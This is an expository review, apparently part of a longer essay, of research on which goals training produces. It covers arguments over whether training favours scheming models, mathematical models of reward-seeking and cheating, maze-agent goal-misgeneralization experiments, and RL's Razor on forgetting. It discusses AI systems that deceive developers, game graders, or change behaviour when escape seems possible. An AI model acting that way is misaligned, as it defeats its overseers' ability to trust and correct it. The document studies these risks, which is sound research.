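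A supporter of the hazy version can also reply that it was reasonable to take overfitting seriously before anyone knew how deep networks behave. Their success then showed that training is biased against overfitting. That bias need not work against scheming, because a schemer doesn't memorize its training data. It follows the same general strategy during and after training, which leads to different actions when its opportunities change.

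Belrose and Pope offer reasons to expect a bias against scheming. Networks are biased toward functions that vary slowly with their inputs, whereas a schemer must change its behavior sharply when a subtle cue shows that it can escape. Belrose and Pope also argue that deep networks behave like collections of shallower ones, which would make long chains of reasoning difficult.

These biases are hard to apply to goals. Researchers have observed spectral bias when networks learn waves, but an input that looks only slightly different to a person may differ greatly in the network's internal features. Writing out intermediate steps helps transformers compute functions they would otherwise struggle to learn, so the difficulty of long reasoning may not protect us from models that reason in text.

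Belrose and Pope also object that Hubinger's argument compares systems as if each stored its goal separately from the rest of the system. They think this separation is inefficient, because a system that could pursue any goal must keep knowledge that is useless for its present one. In their view, a goal is a description of a pattern in behavior, so it makes no sense to choose goals at random and then derive behavior from them.

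Even an explicit inner objective might not determine what a system does. They imagine a hospital program that generates many plans for an operation and picks the one that a classifier rates least likely to cause a lawsuit. If it generates enough plans, it might choose one in which the staff clean the room forever and never operate. The program would be exploiting an error in the classifier, but it would not be scheming to prevent lawsuits. The example shows that searching for a high score need not produce broad strategic behavior, although the program is much simpler than the systems that worry Hubinger.

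Belrose and Pope put the probability that scheming will emerge spontaneously at perhaps 0.1% or less. Carlsmith gives about 25% for a goal-directed system that understands its situation, performs somewhat above human level and was trained in the standard way on long, varied tasks. The estimates apply to different conditions, but no measured bias towards or against schemers supports either one.

### Reward and what a system wants

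A shorter argument from reinforcement learning is that a system trained to maximize reward will have reward as its goal. Alex Turner rejects this inference in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), arguing that reward changes the computations inside a network, strengthening some of them, but that this does not make reward the network's goal.

When an action earns more than the average reward, training adjusts the weights to make that action more likely in similar situations. The reward affects the size and direction of the adjustment, but the network doesn't need to represent the reward. *Physics of RL* (2026) gives the extreme example of a network that memorizes a good action for every training situation. Such a network would collect full reward without representing the concept of reward.

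In Sober's terms, training selects for computations that lead to reward. These can include wanting coins, following instructions or wanting reward itself. Turner's point is about how the learning rule works, so it doesn't depend on a measured bias. A measured bias is needed to predict which of these computations will dominate. Turner's argument doesn't show that reward can never become a goal. According to *Physics of RL*, developers have already seen models reason about how to get reward without being deliberately taught to.

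### When reward-seeking could win

Two mathematical models from 2026 explore how reinforcement learning chooses among ways of earning reward. The research group Geodesic examined strategies that earn exactly the same amount. Each strategy i has an adjustable score θᵢ, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities pᵢ. Following the gradient of the average reward gives

dθᵢ/dt = pᵢ(rᵢ − r̄)

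where rᵢ is the strategy's reward and r̄ is the current average. Suppose strategies A and B both earn 1, while a third strategy earns 0. If their starting probabilities are 0.2, 0.1 and 0.7, the average reward is 0.3. A's score then rises at a rate of 0.14 and B's at 0.07, so A pulls further ahead even though it is no better than B. Geodesic proves that with exact gradients, the ratio of A's probability to B's keeps growing throughout training.

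Real training estimates the gradient from a limited number of attempts. In Geodesic's simulations, strategies that started with equal probabilities often ended with very different ones, because whichever strategy happened to appear more often early on gained an advantage. Larger batches and lower learning rates reduced this effect.

We can replace A and B with an honest motive and a deceptive one that lead to the same actions in training. The one that is more probable at the start wins, and the rewards during training are the same whichever wins. To apply this to a real system, we would need to know how probable each motive is before reinforcement learning begins. Geodesic does not measure this for ordinary language models, although it cites an experiment with models built to contain a mixture of motives. It also warns that its model doesn't prove that language models behave this way.

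A strategy that is unlikely at the start of training can still become dominant if it gets more reward. In another of Geodesic's examples, honest work on a task gets a reward of 0.8 on average and cheating gets 1. A system that starts with a strong tendency to work honestly may first get better at honest work, but with exact gradients and enough training it eventually learns to cheat.

*Physics of RL* asks when this could happen with reward-seeking, meaning that a system reasons about how its work will be graded and acts on that reasoning. The alternative is to rely on skills that work in a particular environment, without thinking about reward. The model makes several assumptions:

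- Every attempt at a task either involves reward-seeking or doesn't.
- Both approaches can eventually earn full reward, and each improves faster the more often the system uses it.
- Improvement at one approach does not help the other.
- What the system learns in one environment carries over to others, and the effects add up.
- Training covers all environments at the same time and continues until performance stops improving.

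With a single environment, reward-seeking can win out over the ordinary skills in two ways. It may start with higher reward and keep that advantage long enough to spread before they catch up, or it may start with equal reward and improve much faster.

More environments can favor reward-seeking because the same reasoning about graders is useful in all of them, while a trick for one game may be useless in the next. In the model, training can therefore still produce reward-seeking when its starting probability is lower, but this takes more environments. On logarithmic scales, the boundary between training that produces reward-seeking and training that doesn't is roughly a straight line.

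A simpler calculation shows how such a line can arise. By Geodesic's equation, a rare strategy's probability p grows at a rate proportional to p² times the strategy's reward advantage. One factor of p comes from how often the system tries the strategy, and the other from the way softmax converts scores into probabilities. If the advantage disappears at a fixed rate as the ordinary skills improve, the strategy becomes common only if p starts above a threshold. If every new environment adds equally to the push towards reward-seeking but does not speed up the ordinary skills, ten times as many environments lower the threshold to a tenth. So if 100 environments are enough for a starting probability of 1%, about 1,000 are enough for 0.1%.

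In this calculation, if ordinary skills carry over between environments as well as reward-seeking does, learning speeds up equally for both and the threshold stays the same. *Physics of RL* also simulated environments that differ in their starting skills, learning speeds and similarity to one another. Reward-seeking still increased with the variety of environments, provided that it gave an advantage on average and carried over at least as well as the ordinary skills.

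The post does not measure these quantities in a real training run. It describes its assumptions as possibly unrealistic and proposes small experiments in which researchers control the reward advantage, learning speeds and transfer. One reader commented that the model leaves out the effort required to reason about reward. If a system needs the ordinary skill anyway, it may do better to improve that skill than to think about the grader, much as a preference for speed would favor honest systems over schemers.

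The model also predicts something weaker than scheming. The post treats reward-seeking as necessary for deceptive alignment but not equivalent to it. Outside training, a reward-seeker might look for ways to deceive its developers, or it might do what it thinks a good grader would approve of.

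## Experiments on which goals training produces

Researchers have measured which goals training produces in small game-playing agents. They train a network in a game where two goals earn the same reward, then place it in a new situation where the goals call for different actions. The results support predictions from training biases only if someone could have said beforehand which goal the network would pursue.

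### Coins, corners and keys

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, gave the first experimental demonstrations of goal misgeneralization, in which an agent in a new situation competently pursues a goal that matched the intended one only during training. Their best-known example uses CoinRun, a video game in which the agent starts at the left of a level, avoids enemies and obstacles, and earns a reward for reaching a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right end of the level. When the researchers placed it randomly, the agents still avoided the obstacles but usually ran past the coin to the end of the level.

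The trained agents reached the coin more often than an agent that couldn't see it would by accident, so they didn't ignore it completely. Placing the coin randomly in 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the problem.

In a second game, a mouse learned to find cheese that always lay in the upper right corner of a maze. When the cheese was elsewhere, the mouse still went to the corner. In a third game, agents earned a reward for opening chests, each of which used up one key. Training levels had twice as many chests as keys, so every key was useful. In test levels with twice as many keys as chests, the agents routinely collected all the keys before opening the remaining chests.

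Langosco and colleagues expected agents to learn substitutes easier than the intended goal, either because they depend on simpler features or bring reward more often. They built games that contained such substitutes, and the agents learned them with several random seeds. But their evidence that moving right is easier to learn than finding the coin was that the agents learned to move right. They also could not use such a general expectation to predict how strong the preference would be. When they varied the cheese's position within a region around the corner, they were somewhat surprised that the agents kept heading for the corner until the region was quite large.

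Another maze experiment tested whether agents would follow color or shape. The agents learned to reach a yellow diagonal line, then had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line. They chose the gem in 89% of 102 trials. This result still needed an explanation, because a preference for easy features doesn't determine whether color or shape is easier.

### A preference for a color channel

Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, trained more than 1,000 agents to look for that explanation. They first noticed two flaws in the original maze. The program shrinks each picture before the agent receives it, which made the line invisible about half the time but the gem only about 20% of the time. The line and the gem were also slightly different shades of yellow. They redrew both objects in pure colors and used small mazes without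 dead ends, which cut training time from about 40 hours to 40 minutes.

They trained 100 agents that differed only in their random seeds, which set the initial weights and the training mazes. Each agent then faced 1,000 new mazes. Most agents still strongly preferred the yellow gem to the red line, though several had no preference. When a green line replaced the red one, many agents preferred the line, which looked like a preference for shape.

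The network receives a picture as three grids of numbers, for red, green and blue. Pure yellow is full red plus full green. On a black background, the objects therefore appear in the three channels as follows:

| Object | Red channel | Green channel | Blue channel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yellow line (training goal) | line | line | nothing |
| Yellow gem | gem | gem | nothing |
| Red line | line | nothing | nothing |
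| Green line | nothing | line | nothing |

An agent can find the yellow line using only the red channel or only the green channel. If it uses only the green channel, it can't detect the red line and goes to the gem. A green line is identical to the training goal in that channel, so the same agent can prefer the green line to the gem. An agent that uses only the red channel does the opposite. An apparent preference for color or shape can therefore come from an arbitrary choice of channel.

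Ramanauskas and Şimşek proposed this explanation after seeing the results for the green line, then tested it. They suspected that the textured backgrounds had favored one channel, so they trained 100 new agents on black backgrounds. The results for red and green lines became much more alike, as the explanation implies. Given a choice between a red line and a green one, the agents split roughly evenly. An agent's preference between those two lines also explained 56% of the variation in its preference between the yellow gem and the red line, a clear relationship that still leaves room for other causes. One agent, however, preferred the green line to the red line and the red line to the yellow gem, so it may have learned the shape.

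We can use the explanation to work out which preferences are possible, but not which one a given seed will produce. To look for rare outcomes, the researchers trained 512 agents to reach a white line, which is visible in all three channels. Only one agent navigated well and strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line. They would probably have missed this outcome if they had trained only a few agents.

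### Predicting preferences from the training history

Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, built a model that predicts an agent's preferences from the goals it trained on. Their agents were convolutional networks with 4.8 million weights that moved through 8 × 8 mazes. The goal was an object with one of three colors (black, red or blue) and one of four shapes (cross, plus, diamond or ring). An agent earned 1 point for reaching it, which ended the episode, and lost 0.1 points for every other step.

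Some agents trained in a single stage, while others went through a second stage with its own goal. Some mazes also contained a distractor, an object that had no effect on the reward. Of the 298 agents, 12 had one stage and no distractor, 96 had two stages and no distractor, and 190 had distractors in at least part of their training.

Brown and Young then put two objects in each maze. With one new color and two new shapes, there were 24 possible objects and 276 pairs. Each agent played 100 episodes with each pair, and the experimenters recorded how often it reached each object first and how often it reached neither.

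Each agent's choices mostly followed a single ranking of the objects, even though training had not taught the agents how to rank most of them. Brown and Young gave each object a score for each agent, much as chess ratings score players. The difference between two scores gives the probability of choosing one object over the other. Scores fitted to three quarters of the pairs correctly predicted the more frequent choice in 89.7% of the remaining pairs, excluding near-ties. This consistency makes it useful to speak of preferences, although it doesn't prove that the network represents a goal internally.

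#### The latent-policy-gradient model

The model replaces the network's 4.8 million weights with ten latent variables, w. It describes an object by a list φ of ten entries, one for each color and shape, with a 1 for each feature the object has and a 0 for the rest. The object's value to the agent is

v = φ·Sw

S is the saliency matrix, whose fixed entries determine how quickly the agent comes to value each feature and how training on one feature affects the others. When the agent faces objects a and b, the model's probabilities of reaching a, b and neither are proportional to e^(v_a), e^(v_b) and 1, respectively.

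The model then simulates training on w instead of on the network. With one goal and no distractor, the probability of reaching the goal is p = 1/(1 + e^(−v)), and the simulation climbs the gradient of

J = p + τh(p)

where h(p) is the entropy, which is highest when p is 1/2. This term keeps p below 1, since real agents don't always reach their goals. Each update changes w in proportion to

(1 − τv) p(1 − p) Sᵀφ

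The updates stop when v = 1/τ. The fitted τ is 0.698, so the goal's value ends at 1.43 and the probability of reaching it at 81%. Since every update points along Sᵀφ, a stage that starts at w₀ ends at

w = w₀ + [(1/τ − φ·Sw₀) / ‖Sᵀφ‖²] Sᵀφ

This is the nearest setting of w that gives the goal the required value. Gradient descent follows the same rule in the two-weight network. A second stage starts where the first ended, so the effects of the first goal can persist. With a distractor, the updates also move w in a second direction, which lowers the distractor's value.

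The diagonal entries of the matrix SSᵀ measure the strength of each feature: 8.9 for a cross, 6.1 for a ring or a plus, 4.8 for blue, 4.5 for red, 3.5 for a diamond and 1.6 for black, which is also the color of the maze walls. The other entries measure confusion between features, meaning how training on one feature changes the value of another. For example, training on diamonds raises the value of circles and lowers the value of rings.

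The fitted matrix gives the following values for three training histories, if we assume for simplicity that all latent variables start at zero:

| Training goals | Value of red | Value of cross | Value of diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red cross | 0.47 | 0.97 | −0.05 |
| Red diamond | 0.80 | −0.20 | 0.63 |
| Red diamond, then red cross | 1.07 | 0.36 | 0.60 |

After the first stage on red diamonds, a red cross already has a value of 0.60 because it is red. The second stage has to add only 0.83 to reach 1.43, and red supplies part of that increase. The agent therefore learns to value crosses much less than it would have without the first stage, while its preference for diamonds hardly changes. Brown and Young observed the same pattern across their real agents. Preferences from the first stage persisted, features that both goals shared became stronger, and these features held back the learning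 of new ones.

#### How well the model predicts

The model has 57 adjustable numbers, which all 298 agents share: 55 in the saliency matrix, τ, and a common starting value for w. The table shows its average prediction error, measured as the KL divergence of the predicted choice frequencies from the observed ones. (KL divergence measures how much two probability distributions differ, and is zero when they are identical.)

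| Method | Fitted to all agents | New training histories | Fitted to one stage, tested on two | Fitted without distractors, tested with them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 0.151 | 0.153 | 0.185 | 0.154 |
| Model that ignores the order of stages | 0.153 | 0.155 | 0.202 | 0.158 |
| Model that uses only the last stage | 0.204 | 0.207 | 0.264 | 0.190 |
| Equal probabilities | 0.368 | 0.368 | 0.378 | 0.366 |

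The model's error hardly rises on training histories it was not fitted to, so it isn't just summarizing the agents used to fit it. It also works for new kinds of training. When the experimenters fitted it only to agents trained in one stage, its error on agents trained in two stages was about half the error from assigning equal probabilities. Scores fitted separately to each agent's choices do better, with an error of 0.092, but they need 7,152 numbers and can't predict a new agent.

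In this study, unlike the two earlier ones, Brown and Young predict an agent's preferences before looking at the agent. But their predictions depend on a saliency matrix that they fitted to the behavior of similar agents rather than calculated from the architecture or the learning algorithm. Someone who changed the network would probably have to train a new set of agents and fit the matrix again. The results therefore show only that measured biases can predict goals within one family of agents.

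The results also bear on Hubinger's question about path dependence. Earlier stages matter, because a model that uses only the last stage makes much worse predictions. Including the order of the stages improves the predictions only slightly on average, although order strongly affected some agents whose two goals shared a feature.

Brown and Young trained all the agents with the same architecture and the same standard learning algorithm, PPO, in at most two stages. They used only one seed for each training history, and argue that having many similar histories partly makes up for this. However, Ramanauskas and Şimşek found that changing the seed alone can reverse a preference, and without repeated runs we can't tell how much of the model's remaining error is due to chance. The model also adds up the values of separate features, so it can't describe an agent that pursues red crosses but is indifferent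 to other red objects and other crosses.

### Shape in one maze and color in another

Brown and Young found that shape usually guided their agents more strongly than color, whereas Langosco and colleagues' agents chose color. These results conflict less than they seem to, because the strength of a preference depends on the particular shape or color. In Brown and Young's experiments, an agent trained on a red cross strongly preferred crosses to red objects, while one trained on a red diamond strongly preferred red objects and only weakly preferred diamonds. The fitted values in the table above are consistent with this.

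The colors also differed. Yellow and red share a channel, so an agent's choice of the yellow gem may be weak evidence that it responds to color as a person understands it. Brown and Young's red and blue objects, by contrast, each used a single, separate channel.

The original maze environment also made shapes hard to see. Its images were 64 pixels wide and its mazes had up to 25 squares on a side, so a square could be less than 3 pixels wide, compared with 16 in Brown and Young's mazes. Low resolution can't be the whole explanation, because agents still favored the yellow gem in Ramanauskas and Şimşek's small mazes, where the shapes were visible.

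The networks and backgrounds also differed, and neither group changed these factors one at a time. Brown and Young note that their result is consistent with earlier findings that image classifiers prefer shape to color. A prediction based on those findings would have been wrong about the choice between the yellow gem and the red line.

### Changing the objective

Designers may be able to avoid an unintended goal without knowing the bias that favors it. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025), Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues kept the network and the PPO algorithm the same and changed what training optimizes.

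Ordinary reinforcement learning maximizes the average reward over a fixed mix of levels. Suppose the best possible score in each level is 1 and the cheese is away from the corner in 1% of levels. A mouse that always goes to the corner loses at most 0.01 on average. If training stops once the average reward is within 0.01 of the best possible, it can produce this mouse. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that such a policy exists whenever the share of levels that distinguish the two goals is no larger than the allowed gap from the best average.

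Their alternative uses regret, the gap between a policy's score on a level and the best possible score there. An adversary chooses the mix of levels that makes the regret as large as possible, and training minimizes the regret on that mix. The adversary would give the corner-seeking mouse only levels with the cheese outside the corner, so its regret could rise to 1. They prove that if a policy is within a given tolerance of the best on this objective, its score on any mix of the same levels is within that tolerance of the best possible, even if the mix appears only after training.

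The experiments tested the theorems in three maze games. In one the cheese was usually in a corner, in another it was usually on a dish, and the third used keys and chests. Ordinary training produced the unintended goal in the corner and chest games until about 10% of levels distinguished the two goals. In the dish game, 1% was enough to prevent this. All the regret-based methods learned the intended goal in the corner game at 1%. The strongest remained robust in every game even at 0.001%, but it required a program that calculates the best possible score for each level.

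Without that program, regret is harder to estimate. In the chest game, a method that estimated the best score from the agent's past results did worse than ordinary training. The agent rarely scored well by chance in levels where the goals conflict, so the adversary underestimated the regret in those levels. The approach also assumes that the designers can create such levels and reward the right behavior in them.

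The theorems correctly predicted the difference between the two objectives, but not from an implicit bias. Abdel Sadek and colleagues say they describe which policies an objective permits and don't model inductive bias. The theorems therefore can't explain why ordinary training needed ten times as many distinguishing levels for the corner as for the dish. Regret-based training avoids the bias by changing the levels the agent sees so that fewer goals fit equally well.

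### Reinforcement learning and the starting model

Language models begin reinforcement learning after pretraining, and a new task usually has many correct responses. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, argue that reinforcement learning favors the solution closest to the starting model.

They measure closeness by KL divergence. If the starting model gives response y the probability π₀(y) and the trained model gives it π(y), the divergence is

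D(π‖π₀) = Σ π(y) log(π(y)/π₀(y))

Suppose a question has two correct answers. The starting model gives A with probability 30%, B with probability 10% and a wrong answer otherwise. Many trained models would always be right, but they differ in their distance from the start:

| Trained model | Probability of A | Probability of B | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps the original 3:1 ratio | 75% | 25% | 0.92 |
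| Always gives A | 100% | 0% | 1.20 |
| Always gives B | 0% | 100% | 2.30 |

Shenfeld and colleagues prove that the perfect solution closest to the starting model, as measured by KL divergence, always removes the wrong answers and scales up the rest. They then describe policy gradient, the basic method of reinforcement learning for language models, as repeatedly sampling the model's own responses, keeping the correct ones, and moving the model toward the resulting distribution. They also prove that this process converges to that closest solution. KL divergence from the starting model thus acts as a hidden term in the objective, even when the designers add no penalty for it.

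#### The theorem's conditions

The theorem covers a single choice from a finite set of responses, each with a reward of 0 or 1. It requires the models that training can reach to form an exponential family of distributions that contains a perfect solution. Neural networks generally don't form such a family, as Shenfeld and colleagues acknowledge. The second step must also be exact each time, or its errors must add up to a finite amount.

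Ordinary gradient steps can violate the last condition. Under Geodesic's equation for separate response scores, the ratio between the two correct answers, A and B, grows from 3:1 to about 24:1 by the time the model is right 99% of the time, and in the limit A gets all the probability. The chance of a wrong answer falls roughly as 1/t after t steps, so its sum over all steps is infinite. Training still ends at the single answer closer to the starting model, but not at the closest solution. The theorem therefore describes an idealized learner, and experiments are needed to find out whether real training stays close to the starting model.

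#### Experiments on forgetting

Shenfeld and colleagues compared reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate given answers. They trained a language model with 3 billion weights on mathematics, science questions and using software tools, and a robot-control model on picking up a can. They tested both models on older, unrelated tasks. Performance on those tasks hardly changed as the new skill improved under reinforcement learning, but it fell much more under supervised fine-tuning, especially after training on mathematics.

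A smaller experiment tested the explanation by training a network to label pictures of digits, with any even digit counted as correct for a picture of an even digit. The KL divergence from the starting model on this task explained 96% of the variation in how much the network forgot about a second task, compared with 71% for the language models. Both figures use D(π₀‖π), while the theorem uses D(π‖π₀), which explained 93% in the small experiment.

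If staying close to the starting model prevents forgetting, supervised fine-tuning should forget little when its training answers come from the perfect solution closest to that model. Shenfeld and colleagues calculated that solution for the digit task and trained a network on it. The network forgot even less than those trained with reinforcement learning. This is good evidence for the explanation because they derived the prediction before running the test.

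*Retaining by Doing* (Chen, Razin and colleagues, 2026) also found that reinforcement learning causes less forgetting, in two families of language models with up to 8 billion weights. Many developers add an explicit KL penalty to reinforcement learning, which could have explained the difference. Removing the penalty usually changed little, although it mattered for one family on the instruction-following task. Both groups attribute the reduced forgetting mainly to on-policy data, meaning responses the current model generates during training.

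One comparison by Chen and colleagues is harder to reconcile with the theorem. They had the starting model generate responses, kept the correct ones and used them for supervised fine-tuning. By Shenfeld and colleagues' argument, these responses come from the closest perfect solution, yet models trained on them forgot more than models trained with reinforcement learning. A lower learning rate reduced the forgetting but also the gain on the new task. Generating new responses at the start of each pass through the data helped substantially. A good target distribution may therefore not be enough if the model trains repeatedly on a fixed sample from it.

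Chen and colleagues also constructed a case where the advantage disappears, in which the model is a single bell curve that has to move from an old task to a new one. The model lost 0.70 of its overlap with the old task under the method that corresponds to reinforcement learning, and 0.64 under the one that corresponds to supervised fine-tuning. When the model had two bell curves, one for each task, the reinforcement learning method lost less. They consider this case closer to real language models, which can already do many things.

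#### From forgetting to goals

These experiments measure what a model can still do after training, not which goal it pursues. But RL's Razor implies that the starting model is important for predicting that goal. If two goals are equally rewarded, reinforcement learning should favor one that leads to responses the starting model already gives often over one whose responses are rare.

However, KL divergence compares responses, not the reasons for them. An honest model and a schemer that respond identically to every training question are equally far from the starting model, so we can't use the theorem to predict which one training will produce. We could use it to distinguish them only if they wrote out different reasoning and that reasoning counted as part of the response.

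### Optimizers and weight decay

None of these studies changes only the optimizer or only the weight decay and then measures which goal the agent pursues. The closest is a side test in *RL's Razor*, where Shenfeld and colleagues varied weight decay in their language-model experiments, found no significant effect and left it at zero. But they were testing for forgetting and performance on the new task, so weight decay may still affect goals. The agents in the maze experiments all learned with PPO, and the differences between them came from their seeds, their training goals or the levels they saw.

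Researchers could use Brown and Young's mazes to test whether the optimizer affects which goals an agent learns. They would train agents on the same goals with several optimizers and several seeds for each, then fit a saliency matrix for every optimizer. If the matrices differed more between optimizers than between groups of seeds, the optimizer would have a measurable effect on goals. Until someone runs such a test, the evidence that optimizers change what networks learn comes from studies of predictions, features and forgetting.
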